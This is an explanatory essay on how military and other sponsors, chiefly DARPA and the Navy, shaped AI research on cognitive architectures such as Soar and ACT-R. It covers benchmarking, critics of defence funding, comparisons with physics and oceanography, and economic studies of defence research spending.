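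Some researchers move knowledge in the other direction, from the older architectures to language models. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes how Wu and colleagues trained a version of the language model Llama 2 on expert decisions made by ACT-R. Others want to replace the older architectures. *From Language to Action* (2026) examines whether a language model can serve as the core of a robot's cognitive architecture, with the memory and reasoning that Soar or ACT-R would otherwise supply.

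### The architects' reply

Agents built on commercial language models now do much of the general work that these architectures were meant to do. Given an instruction in ordinary English, an agent can plan the job, use other software, write programs, recover from a mistake and then move on to an unrelated task. Nobody has to write rules for each task. AIs that produce fluent text no longer fit the description that Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird gave in The Conversation, which was of specialised systems for narrowly defined tasks.

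Language agents share some features with the older systems. A language model on its own only continues a text, so developers surround it with a store of past events, a store of facts, a set of tools and a loop that selects the next action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) used this resemblance to organise the new field. It cites the main Soar papers and the Pittsburgh algebra trial of Anderson's tutors. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) traces the same lineage and examines which of the old mechanisms have not carried over.

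The architectures' designers first point to memory as an advantage over language models. Soar automatically records its experience and can retrieve a particular event later, while a language model has no record of earlier sessions unless other software supplies one. This advantage has shrunk because developers can add such software. The agent in *From Language to Action* builds up memories over repeated runs.

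Their argument about learning is stronger. In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, Laird, Wray and colleagues observe that transformers, the networks behind language models, learn offline from huge existing datasets, whereas a Soar agent learns while it works. They propose putting a transformer inside Soar and training it continuously on the agent's own experience. But continuous training would have to overcome the problem that L2M was set up to study, and the architectures' other strengths were always better documented than their ability to learn from experience. The simulated pilots flew without such learning, and IDA found that most systems could only refine what they already knew.

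The main advantage of the older designs is predictability. An engineer can read Soar's rules and trace a decision back to the ones that fired. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) aims to go further and prove mathematically that a model will always behave within set limits. Soar's publication list includes a related 2026 paper on translating Soar models for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state. Nobody can yet verify a whole commercial language model in these ways.

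The last two advantages conflict. A proof about a set of rules may no longer hold once the agent learns a new rule, so somebody has to check it again or switch learning off. Using a language model for part of the job creates a similar problem, because the proof covers Soar's rules but not the model's answers.

### Keeping the old systems running

Both architectures still have users. Soar is free, open-source software, and its publication list for 2025 and 2026 includes work on drones, factory assistance, underwater navigation and lane changes by self-driving cars. But the people who designed Soar are near the end of their careers. Rosenbloom retired in 2022. He recalls in his memoir that when he and Laird left Carnegie Mellon in 1984, Newell was so worried about Soar's future that he told them staying in Pittsburgh was in the national interest.

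Psychologists still use ACT-R. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) uses it to study how people infer what a speaker leaves unsaid. For instance, listeners who hear that Mary paid the cashier may conclude that she does not usually pay. The German Research Foundation, a civilian agency, funded the work.

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation gave $299,138 to a project in Pittsburgh to plan a new way of supporting ACT-R. The NSF award describes ACT-R as the most successful cognitive architecture, but says its model for funding, development and user support "fundamentally limits its reach". The project was to interview scientists and engineers, hold workshops and design a new organisation that would attract users from robotics, AI and the social sciences. The grant was for planning rather than work on the architecture, and was less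 than a quarter of what DARPA had agreed to pay IntelliCorp for its generic expert system, even before adjusting for inflation. The grant ended on 31 July 2026.

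## By what means did sponsors steer the research?

Sponsors chose the problems a system had to solve, required demonstrations, set scoring rules, decided how many people to pay and picked which applicants to fund. Some of these decisions changed researchers' theories of how a mind could work. Others changed only what researchers applied a theory to, or how a proposal described it.

### Military reasons on paper

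From 1970 every request for a new or extended DARPA project had to include a section on military relevance. Edward Feigenbaum, the expert-systems researcher at Stanford, recalled in a 1989 interview that "what we all knew about the military could be put in a thimble" (quoted in Koch and Peterson, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, 2024). His group tried to write the justifications anyway. DARPA's staff thought the results were silly, so they wrote their own and attached them to the copies that went to the agency's front office, but not to Stanford's copies. According to Feigenbaum, the only researchers who saw them were students who later obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act.

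In this case DARPA changed only the description of the work. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* notes that DARPA considered military use even in its most basic funding decisions, but that its computing office in the 1960s often interpreted military use very broadly. A statement of military purpose in an old proposal may therefore be better evidence of what DARPA's managers had to tell their superiors than of what the researchers were doing.

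### The choice of problem

DARPA's choice of speech understanding in 1971 had a much deeper effect. Speech sounds are ambiguous, so listeners use their knowledge of words, grammar and the subject to work out what a speaker said. Carnegie Mellon's researchers wanted a program that could use all of these together. In HEARSAY-II they put each kind of knowledge in a separate component, and the components shared a database called a blackboard.

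For example, the component for sounds might post "ships" and "chips" to the blackboard as equally likely. The component for topic could then find "harbour" earlier in the sentence and raise the score of "ships". Neither component has to call the other directly, so a programmer can add a new source of knowledge without rewriting the rest. The National Research Council considers the blackboard a significant advance for AI in general. It was a new idea about how to organise a mind, and it resembles the global workspace in IDA, the Navy's job-finding agent. DARPA changed the theory by choosing a problem that existing theories could not handle.

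DARPA's choice of air combat for Soar in the 1990s mainly changed what Soar was used for, but it also affected which parts of the theory anyone tested, because the team switched off learning.

Researchers also influenced these choices. Newell helped to scale down the speech program, and Feigenbaum remembered meetings in the early 1970s at which 20 or 30 leading researchers spent a few days discussing science and helping DARPA plan its next year or two.

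### Demonstrations, scores and team size

In AI's early decades, researchers usually chose their own demonstrations, often toy problems such as moving blocks around in a simulated world. Roger Schank, a leading researcher on language, called this the "gee-whiz" definition of AI. Programs that did well on small problems often failed on larger ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew so quickly. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, used the term "fallacy of the first step" for the assumption that a toy success meant the way ahead was clear.

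A sponsor that had paid for a lot of early research had good reason to set its own demonstrations. But when DARPA set them for the Autonomous Land Vehicle, its schedule shaped the application and left little time to develop a general theory of vision.

Sponsors could use scoring rules to make researchers keep a part of the theory that they could have dropped for a demonstration. PAL's yearly tests scored improvement, so each team's assistant had to learn, but the team chose how.

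The effect of team size is harder to document, but a sponsor that hires hundreds of specialists will probably get a design made of many parts, whatever theory the project started with. PAL's hundreds of researchers produced many separate components that engineers then had to reconcile, while the small group that built the simulated pilots could put all its knowledge into a single set of rules.

Large budgets also changed who did the work. About 60 per cent of Strategic Computing's money was for industry, according to the National Research Council. More than 20 of the programme's 30 prime contractors for software and AI were established defence contractors. Between 1984 and 1988, federal spending on applied AI research roughly tripled, from $61.5 million to $188 million, while spending on basic research almost doubled, to $86 million. DARPA's own budget for basic AI research rose too, from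 $21.6 million to $36 million. DARPA therefore shifted the field towards applications by increasing applied funding faster, without having to cut theoretical work.

### Who got funded

Koch and Peterson write that for about three decades DARPA gave leading researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT grants of two to three million dollars a year, with few conditions. Feigenbaum said that outsiders saw an "in" group of students of Newell, Simon, Minsky and a few others. He himself said that the agency had focused on excellence, but he had been Simon's student, so he was describing a system that had favoured him.

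Ben Goertzel's company, Novamente, had a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle any kind of problem. The company applied to BICA, DARPA's program for brain-based architectures, and Goertzel (2005) told a mailing list that DARPA had rejected the proposal "with zero explanation". At about the same time, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, turned down another Novamente application after reviewers had given it nearly the highest marks in every category. Goertzel concluded that agencies awarded such money as much on political grounds as on scientific ones.

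Goertzel's account is weak evidence on this point because he was a disappointed applicant, and high marks do not guarantee a grant when other applicants may have scored higher. He also offered a less personal explanation. There was so little money for general AI that any announcement attracted many applicants, and busy reviewers could not judge a whole architecture from a short application. He doubted that they had read the longer publications he cited. He also admitted that the average quality of work on general AI was not very high.

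Goertzel had won many government grants and contracts for narrower work, such as bioinformatics and language processing. These awards did not change his theory, but the agencies influenced which of his ideas he could afford to pursue. He kept developing Novamente's design slowly, and kept writing proposals when he would rather have been building it.

Sponsors have sometimes ruled out a whole approach. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, found that until about 2020 Defense Department officials considered deep learning unsuitable for military problems. In calls for basic research from 2017 and 2018 they complained of its "crippling fragility", and in several calls they barred applicants from using it. By 2024 they had devoted an entire call to generative adversarial networks, a deep-learning method in which one network produces fake examples and another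 tries to detect them. The department was choosing between theories, but it often followed academic fashion, as techniques tended to appear in its calls shortly after they became prominent in research.

### Do researchers specialise unless somebody pays them to integrate?

In their 2020 history of DARPA's integrated systems, Ron Brachman and two other former DARPA managers argue that the push to build a complete system usually has to come from an outside sponsor with a big challenge and a big budget, because specialists in vision, language or planning naturally concentrate on their own subject. DARPA supported the article, and all three managers had worked on programs that it praises.

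Some sponsors steered research by funding tasks that required several abilities to work together. In 1966 the Stanford Research Institute began work for DARPA on Shakey, a wheeled robot that could push boxes from room to room. Shakey had to see a box, plan a route and drive there, so its builders had to do basic research on vision, planning and language and make the results work together. DARPA stopped paying for it in 1972. DARPA's later driverless car races required vehicles to both see and steer well. In 2004 none of the 15 finalists got further than nine miles along a 142-mile desert course. A year and a half later several vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's won $2 million.

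The history of cognitive architectures does not fit the claim so well. Newell, Anderson and the Common Model project all needed funding, but they pursued unified theories for their own scientific reasons. Goertzel was eager to build a complete system without any sponsor's prompting, but he could not get the money.

The claim is more convincing for projects the size of PAL, because hundreds of specialists at rival universities are unlikely to combine their programs unprompted. Even then, the argument relies heavily on specialisation being "natural". The former managers describe it as something researchers drift into and DARPA corrects, but from the mid-1980s DARPA was also paying researchers to specialise.

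### What the speech contests rewarded

Speech recognition had a bad reputation among funders. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into petrol. DARPA's speech program in the 1970s ended in an argument about whether its systems had met its requirements. Managers also had trouble judging AI projects in general. Koch and Peterson, drawing on Roland and Shiman, describe a "code of silence" among researchers, who avoided embarrassing one another in front of funders, so a manager had to judge a project partly by whether the speaker looked nervous and the audience looked bored.

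In 1985 a program manager named Allen Sears, who had only a small budget, proposed a contest that would give DARPA a number. It worked as follows:

1. DARPA chose a task, such as transcribing sentences read aloud.
2. Each team built a system for the task.
3. The systems transcribed recordings that the teams had not heard before.
4. Evaluators counted the words each system got right.
5. The best system won the grant, and every team had to share its methods.

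People called this benchmarking, and later the Common Task Framework. Koch and Peterson say that researchers gave up much of their autonomy, because DARPA now defined the problem and what counted as progress. The National Research Council describes a gentler arrangement, in which managers and funded researchers, having learned from the quarrel of the 1970s, agreed on the tests. Both accounts may be right, since researchers could help write the tests and still be bound by them.

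Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules, and BBN entered one based on a hidden Markov model. This statistical method treats speech as a chain of unseen units, such as parts of words, each likely to produce certain sounds. The program estimates the probabilities from recordings and finds the most likely chain for a new recording. BBN's system won narrowly. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical method won easily.

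John Makhoul, who had helped build BBN's system, recalled that linguists used to dismiss such models as "dumb engineering". Scoring the systems had settled a theoretical argument that years of discussion had not. DARPA did not discover the method through the contests, though. Two Carnegie Mellon students, James and Janet Baker, had used hidden Markov models for speech in DARPA's program of the 1970s, then taken their ideas to IBM and later founded a company. The National Research Council concludes that a sponsor should support competing approaches, including unfashionable ones, because nobody could have predicted which would win.

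The contests pulled researchers away from integrated systems. Entries were scored on the number of words they recognised correctly, so a system gained nothing by working out what the speaker wanted, remembering it the next day or acting on it. A team that spent a year connecting its recogniser to a planner would probably have lost to one that spent the year on accuracy. Other strengths also became harder to see in published results. Machine-learning researchers had often published learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. Over time they largely replaced these with tables of final accuracy, which don't show whether a system needed ten examples or a million. Soar's supporters could point out that people could read its rules and that it learned while performing a task, but the tables recorded neither strength.

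The desert race was also a public test with a simple score, but it rewarded integration because DARPA scored whole vehicles.

### How much did benchmarking narrow the field?

By 1999 the National Research Council had reported a concern that shared tests had narrowed the range of approaches, although the tests also spread successful techniques quickly. British and French universities and companies joined DARPA's contractors in the evaluations. Koch and Peterson looked for later narrowing in 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on deep learning surged from 2013, while the number on the other methods they tracked stayed roughly flat.

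*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks excel at it. Because these networks are hard to interpret, they are difficult to judge in any other way, so researchers rely on benchmarks even more. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, add that benchmark data is often put together somewhat arbitrarily and may represent the real task poorly.

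But Koch and Peterson's own history shows that benchmarks alone did not produce a single dominant method. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks competed during the 1990s and 2000s, when benchmarks were already widespread. The field narrowed after graphics chips and huge collections of labelled images became available, and technology companies could afford more of both than universities could.

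Many of DARPA's benchmarking principles had already appeared in Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out. DARPA contributed the authority and money that made them the norm, which helped move the field from symbolic AI to machine learning. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives a similar chronology and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they broke the statisticians' rule of keeping test data locked away and still worked.

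Researchers who lived through the change disagree about it. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 people who work on language processing for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Senior researchers remembered "patient money" from DARPA that came with no required results, and demonstrations that impressed people because no machine had done such things before. One of them blamed Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, for a new "show me the metrics" attitude, with yearly tests. Some regretted that ideas that did badly at first, including neural networks, had lost support. Others said that benchmarks had rescued the field from theories people liked for their elegance, and one said that comparing results "really brought people together to exchange ideas".

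The most favourable account is by Wayne himself and the linguist Mark Liberman. Its summary on the website of AAAI, the association for AI researchers, credits DARPA's advances in language technology to clear numerical goals, strong funding over several years and the common tests. Wayne was judging his own program, but the statistical methods that won his contests did go into commercial products.

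### The critics of military money

In the 1980s the main organised opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group founded in Palo Alto. Three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of Strategic Computing in 1984. They argued that any computer system may act wrongly in a situation its designers did not anticipate, and that war is full of such situations. AI would not remove this limit, they said, so relying on it for decisions with potentially catastrophic results was dangerous. DARPA's land vehicle and Soar's simulated pilots later failed in conditions their programmers had not expected, which gave the argument some support.

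Terry Winograd of Stanford, another prominent member, also worried about the universities. He had made his name with a language program he wrote at MIT's AI laboratory, which DARPA supported. In a 1987 paper he accepted that Strategic Computing offered universities real benefits, but warned that its money came with subtle conditions that were hard to untangle. Such conditions were unusually visible in the Navy project, in which the Navy asked Carnegie Mellon's researchers to improve a program after removing its classified contents.

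In a 1997 essay, Philip Agre, who also trained at MIT, argued that AI's central terms had a broad everyday meaning and a narrow technical one. "Planning" could mean thinking ahead or a particular procedure for finding a sequence of steps. Researchers shifted between the two meanings without intending to deceive anybody, which made their methods seem to apply almost everywhere. This would help explain how a scientist and a general could agree on a project while expecting different things from it.

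Agre also thought that AI's standard picture of action, in which a mind makes a plan and then carries it out, poorly described ordinary life, where people mostly improvise. The picture arguably fits the work of a military headquarters better than everyday tasks such as cooking. But not every researcher with military funding adhered to it. Soar's simulated pilots, for example, could abandon a manoeuvre as soon as the enemy did something unexpected.

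In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards described a Cold War vision of the world as one enclosed system that computers could monitor and control. In a passage that Widder and colleagues quote, he wrote that cognitive psychology in the same decades "reconstructed both humans and animals as cybernetic machines and digital computers." Once psychologists described a person as an information processor, engineers could treat that person as a component of a command system. ONR's models of console operators, which had separate processors for eyes and hands, fit this description closely.

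Edwards's argument is about where such theories came from and why they were attractive, not whether they are true. Kieras and Meyer's predictions of operators' speed held up in tests, and the Navy's reasons for wanting them do not make them wrong. But those reasons help explain why the Navy paid for a theory of operators' reaction times rather than a theory of something like grief.

### What grant calls ask for

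Suchman returned to the subject forty years later with David Gray Widder and Sireesh Gururaja. They collected 7,187 documents, mostly calls for proposals, that Defense Department agencies issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They searched and sorted the documents with software and read selected ones closely. They describe a "mutual enlistment" in which officials adopt the techniques that academics are excited about and academics adopt the officials' problems.

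Critics of military funding mainly dispute the idea that basic research is morally separate from weapons. In 2024 the US Department of Defense advertised fellowships for "blue sky" research but required the work to relate to long-term national security needs. The Army Research Office invited historically Black colleges to study laser sensing and suggested that the work could help with artillery targeting. Applicants who want to win funding learn to see their research as the department does, and calling it "basic" lets them avoid asking what the results are for.

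Widder and colleagues also identify a recurring formula they call "one small problem". Officials praise a technique, name an obstacle to its military use and offer money to remove the obstacle, which makes past spending look worthwhile and more spending look necessary. In 2021, for example, they praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, for its success at chess and Go, then questioned whether it would work on practical problems.

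The wording of a funding call can change the subject of the research. While revising a 2013 call for social science, officials replaced "belief formation" with "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm. In 2016 the department's neuroscience fellowships covered sleep-deprived troops and devices to help people recover from brain injuries. Later, officials wanted brain research to inspire new AI and the devices to connect troops to AI systems.

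A test problem can contain assumptions, as DARPA's Mind's Eye program of 2010 shows. DARPA wanted a camera for unmanned vehicles that could recognise actions, report anything unusual and predict what would happen next. In its example, a boy carrying a box walks towards a soldier, and the system predicts that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real conflict the boy's approach might lead the soldier to shoot him. Someone has to decide what the camera should treat as normal, and DARPA's engineers did so from a military point of view.

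Grant calls are limited evidence because officials write them before anyone has done the research. Feigenbaum's story also shows that military language can be just decoration. Widder and colleagues chose which calls to read closely, and they describe their findings as indicative. They are also open about their position. In their acknowledgements, they thank Carnegie Mellon, with evident irony, for the enthusiasm for the military that inspired the paper, and they disclose that military funding supports part of Gururaja's other work.

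### Newell's freedom

Newell described his relations with military sponsors very differently. He recalled that DARPA gave researchers a free hand, and he wrote in 1984 that nothing like its support had been in "our wildest imaginings". According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), he said in a talk in December 1991, seven months before his death, that his career had been aimed single-mindedly at understanding the human mind. His work supports this account, since he kept looking for a general theory of thought through decades of military funding.

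This is a good reply to the claim that military sponsors dictated Newell's theories, but a weaker one to Edwards and Agre. They were concerned with assumptions that sponsors and researchers shared, and a researcher who shares a sponsor's assumptions will not feel any pressure. The reply does not answer the moral objection either, because a scientist can choose a topic freely and still produce something useful for war. Newell was also one of the people DARPA trusted most. Goertzel, who also wanted to build a general mind, would have given a different account of the agency.

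Newell stressed that his first work with Simon reflected the agenda of Carnegie's new business school, which wanted to bring mathematics and behavioural science into the study of management. Their interest in modelling decisions and problem solving was part of that agenda, even though the Air Force and ONR paid for most of the work. But the school itself relied heavily on money from the Ford Foundation, the Air Force and ONR.

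## Would the research have gone differently without military money?

Newell spent his career trying to understand the mind, largely on military money. No one can rerun the history of American AI with a different funder to see whether that money changed what he and others built. There are also few researchers without military funding to compare him with, because most federal money for basic AI research came from the Department of Defense. The available evidence is indirect and comes from other sciences with military patrons, architectures built on other money, technologies that DARPA backed at different times, and grant competitions in which some applicants narrowly missed out.

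### The dispute over physics

Historians of physics were the first to debate whether military money had changed research. In 1987 Paul Forman published figures showing that defence agencies, broadly defined, supplied 96 per cent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954 (Kaiser 2020, *Cold War Classroom*). According to Jouvenet's (2022) summary in *L’océan sous surveillance*, Forman argued that money on this scale had turned physicists from trying to understand the laws of nature to pursuing technical feats and gadgets.

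In *Cold war and hot physics*, Daniel Kevles describes defence-related agencies as the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but argues that physicists kept control of their own intellectual program. He argues that physics flourished and diversified under these agencies, with particle physics growing along with microelectronics and other branches that bore directly on national security.

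A harder objection, usually associated with Kevles's side, is that nobody can say physics was diverted without knowing where it would otherwise have gone, which can't be observed. Without the Cold War, physicists might have had far less money, rather than the same money with fewer conditions.

The history of nonlinear optics can support both Forman and Kevles. The field studies light so intense that it changes how a material responds to it. Physics Today reports Benjamin Wilson's argument that it grew out of a hope in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. Forman could count it as a field that owes its existence to a weapon, while Kevles could count it as an addition to fundamental physics that military money paid for.

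Soar's simulated pilots raise the same difficulty. A historian who agreed with Forman would ask what Laird and Rosenbloom might have learned in the 1990s if they had not been putting thousands of rules about air combat into a system with its learning switched off. One who agreed with Kevles would point out that they had settled Soar's basic design before building the pilots and kept it afterwards, and that there might have been no team without DARPA. More evidence about the pilots will not settle the matter, because both accounts fit the facts.

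### What the Navy turned down

Rejected proposals are partial evidence, because they record what scientists wanted to do before a sponsor decided. The historian Naomi Oreskes used such records in a study of American oceanography, which depended heavily on the US Navy for decades after the Second World War. In 1965, Jouvenet recounts, an oceanographer proposed using the research submarine Alvin to look for giant squid in the wild, and the Navy refused. When a Japanese team made the first such sighting forty years later, it was news around the world. Oreskes also found that oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any time in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, and that some wanted to, but the Navy's priorities prevailed.

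The Navy also led oceanographers to things they might have missed. In *Science on a Mission*, a review of Oreskes's book, Watkins and Ohnesorge describe how sonar operators had trouble with the thermocline, a layer where water temperature changes rapidly with depth. Almost everyone else had ignored the thermocline until the Navy paid for research on it. One result was a major theory of how deep water circulates. Alvin, which the Navy had wanted for rescue and salvage, later helped scientists discover hot springs on the ocean floor and the life around them.

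Secrecy did a different kind of damage. The Navy classified measurements of the sea floor, so oceanographers could not discuss them with the geologists best placed to interpret them. Oreskes thinks this delayed the acceptance of plate tectonics. Some oceanographers got round the rules by publishing maps that showed the overall shape of the sea floor without the details.

This is better evidence of diversion than anything in the dispute over physics, because Oreskes can name the research that did not happen. But it comes from only three institutions, and Jouvenet is somewhat uneasy about drawing such broad conclusions from them. Oceanographers also needed ships and submarines that hardly anyone but the Navy could provide, while a researcher with an idea for a cognitive architecture could at least start on an ordinary computer.

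Scientists' choices after a patron withdraws are also informative. After the Cold War, Navy funding fell sharply and oceanographers turned to environmental questions, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* in Issues in Science and Technology. They may have been returning to interests the Navy had held back, or following the next source of money.

The architecture builders mostly carried on as before. Goertzel kept working on general AI after DARPA rejected his proposal, though slowly. When BICA ended, O'Reilly, Anderson and Lebiere combined their models anyway. Soar's designers returned to learning after their work on simulated pilots, and added new learning methods to the architecture. In these cases, the sponsor seems to have affected how much researchers could do more than it affected what they wanted to do. But these researchers all stayed in the field. Anyone who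 gave up on a general architecture in 1988 for lack of a grant would have left no later papers to examine, and no historian seems to have studied DARPA's rejected AI proposals the way Oreskes studied the Navy's.

Oreskes also gives a reason to be careful with scientists' accounts of their own freedom. Oceanographers liked to tell how they had "painted their projects blue", presenting pure research as naval research to get money. She argues that they more often painted their projects white, later playing down how much military aims had shaped the work. Watkins and Ohnesorge list several possible reasons for this, including self-deception, a wish to seem trustworthy, and an anti-communism shared with the Navy, which made the Navy's priorities look natural to scientists.

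In Feigenbaum's account, DARPA's staff supplied the military justifications in Stanford's proposals to make the research look more military than it was. Newell remembered being free to choose his own research. His memory may be accurate, or it may understate the military's influence. But if a scientist's denial of influence counts as a sign of influence, then nothing a scientist says can count against it. That argument makes Newell's testimony weaker evidence without showing that he was wrong.

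### Architectures built on other money

The most direct approach would be to compare architectures that had American defence money with those that did not. Kotseruba and Tsotsos provide the widest list. They collected 195 architectures from 17 surveys, catalogues and searches, and narrowed them to 84 by requiring a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications, with some leniency for the newest. They sort the architectures by how they perceive, remember, learn and choose actions, but not by who funded them, so readers cannot simply count the military-funded ones and compare them with the rest.

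A smaller comparison is possible. The survey names seven architectures whose designers explicitly pursue general intelligence. (It includes ACT-R, although Anderson's main concern was human psychology.)

| Architecture | Where it was developed | Known US defence money | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | American universities | DARPA, from early on | Rules, with search when they run out |
| ACT-R | Carnegie Mellon | ONR, alongside civilian agencies | Human memory and skill |
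| LIDA | University of Memphis | ONR, for its forerunner IDA | A theory of consciousness |
| Sigma | University of Southern California | Its designer worked at an institute the Army set up | A few mechanisms for many abilities |
| CogPrime | Goertzel's companies and collaborators | DARPA rejected its forerunner | Several kinds of reasoning and learning that help one another |
| NARS | China, then the United States | None known | Reasoning with too little knowledge and time |
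| SiMA | Vienna University of Technology | None known | Psychoanalysis |

People evidently pursued general intelligence both with and without Pentagon money, and the designs vary as much within each group as between them. ONR funded a theory of reaction times and a job-finding agent based on a theory of consciousness, which have little in common. The Viennese group started from Freud, a choice that is hard to imagine a military sponsor making, but one example is not enough to conclude that civilian money produces stranger theories.

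Seven cases cannot support much more than this. If four of the seven shared some feature, such as production rules, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that they were exactly the four with defence connections by chance alone. With dozens of features to compare, a perfect match on one of them would mean little. The architectures also differ in age, country, team size and founder, any of which could explain a difference between the two groups.

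Defence funding and prominence seem to go together. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that a small group of architectures appeared in most of their sources. They name ACT-R, Soar, CLARION, ICARUS, EPIC and LIDA, at least four of which had defence funding. The funding may have made them prominent, or officials may have backed architectures that already looked promising. The survey's entry requirements make the question harder to settle, because they included applications and publications, which cost money. An architecture that ran out of money early would not be among the 84 surveyed.

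The survey's timeline is similarly ambiguous. New symbolic architectures, which use explicit rules and facts, were especially common from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, during Strategic Computing. But the commercial boom in expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project also took place in those years. After 2000, most new architectures were hybrids that combined symbols with networks or statistics.

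In 2005, the year DARPA began BICA, the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins helped found Numenta, a private company that built its HTM system on a theory of the brain's cortex, so interest in brain-based designs did not depend on DARPA. The much larger private laboratories at Google and Facebook had more money than any architecture project and no military sponsor, and they chose networks that learn from data. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left these laboratories out of their survey of cognitive architectures because the deep learning work there, in about 2016, solved practical problems without forming a unified framework. The laboratories' choice suggests that defence money, if anything, sustained projects to build minds out of rules and memories rather than keeping researchers away from them.

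The companies were not a neutral comparison either, because they also had their own problems to solve. Facebook's researchers published a step-by-step plan for developing general intelligence, but according to the survey, the topics they actually worked on also suited the company's business.

### Can a sponsor force a technology?

*ARPA and SCI* interprets Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing as concluding that DARPA is too small, relative to the world's economy and total research, to bring about a technology before its time. It can only speed up a technology that is already feasible, by filling gaps that others have left. If Roland and Shiman are right, the sponsor's identity matters less, because military money mostly changes when a technology arrives and seldom whether it does.

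Strategic Computing offers a good example of each. Researchers and students could send computer chip designs to a service called MOSIS, which combined many designs in one production run and sent back working chips within about two months for a few hundred dollars. Chip-making was already mature, but researchers lacked cheap access to it. At its peak in 1989, MOSIS handled 1,880 projects, and its users included the builders of several influential processors. Gallium arsenide, by contrast, was a material that was supposed to replace silicon in faster chips, but neither DARPA's support nor decades of strong commercial incentives made that happen.

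Expert systems fit the pattern too. DARPA got its fast computers, but the generic expert system still failed. Narrower systems found buyers, and the US Department of Commerce put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994. The technology was ready for systems that each solved one customer's problem, which companies were already selling, and more money did not make it general.

Self-driving vehicles fit the thesis less well. DARPA cancelled its land vehicle in 1988 as a disappointment. *ARPA and SCI* traces DARPA's desert races in 2004 and 2005 directly to the vehicles of that period, and doubts that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, would exist without the races. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab kept the research going in between. So money spent on a technology that wasn't ready may not have been wasted, even though the vehicle it paid for was close to useless.

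The races also show how hard it is to tell at the time whether a technology is ripe. After every vehicle failed in 2004, a sceptic could reasonably have called the technology unripe, yet several vehicles finished the next race. Unless somebody can say in advance what a technology still needs, the thesis is nearly circular, because the only evidence that a technology was ripe is that it succeeded.

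Sometimes one can tell in advance that a project is premature. DARPA estimated that the land vehicle's vision system needed computers 250 to 3,300 times as fast as the suitable ones then available. If computer speeds doubled every two years (a rough assumption), closing that gap would take 16 to 23 years from 1984, or until sometime between 2000 and 2007. Stanford's car won the DARPA Grand Challenge in 2005. The match is partly luck, since that car relied heavily on laser scanners and satellite positioning as well as cameras. Still, DARPA's own estimate implied that its vehicle was about two decades early.

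The same arithmetic gives a bad forecast for expert systems. In 1983 DARPA wanted at least 120 times the existing speed, which computers would reach in about 14 years at that rate. Reaching it did not help, because expert systems were limited by a lack of knowledge in a form that programs could use, not by speed. A forecast of this kind works only if the forecaster has picked the right bottleneck.

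General architectures had the same shortage of knowledge. Language models eventually eased it, on computers that technology companies paid for. Another hundred million dollars for Soar in 1990 would therefore probably not have produced today's general-purpose agents. The effect of DARPA spending that money on neural networks is harder to judge. Neural networks also needed more data and faster computers, so an early billion dollars might have failed for lack of both, but it might also have trained a generation of researchers to be ready when the faster computers arrived.

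### What economists have measured

Economists can work around the missing comparison by finding cases where something close to chance decided who got the money. Two recent studies do this for defence research.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, asked whether government research money replaces what companies would have spent anyway. Simply comparing government and company spending would mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already about to grow. The economists therefore used changes in defence research spending predicted from each industry's usual share. For example, if aerospace usually gets 40 per cent of a country's defence research money and a foreign threat leads the government to add $100 million, the prediction for aerospace rises by $40 million, whatever the industry's prospects. They then examined whether companies'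 own research spending rose or fell after such changes, using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France.

When government-funded research in an industry increased by 10 per cent, companies' own research spending increased by about 5 per cent, so defence money on average brought in private money instead of driving it out. But the study measures how much research companies paid for and how it affected productivity, not whether they moved from one subject to another. The result is therefore consistent with both Forman's and Kevles's views.

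The second study, *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024), is closer to the question of steering. It examines a US Air Force program that funds research at small companies. In the program's traditional competitions, the Air Force asks for something very specific, such as a durable conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

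In both kinds of competition, three evaluators scored each application independently, and the budget determined how many of the top scorers won. A company that narrowly won was therefore much like one that narrowly lost, and any later difference between them was probably due to the award. Howell and colleagues made this comparison among 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won this kind of award before. They followed the companies until early 2023. The table gives the effect of winning, in percentage points where they report a clear estimate.

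| Later outcome | Winning a prescribed topic | Winning an open topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defence contract | No significant effect | +11.4 |
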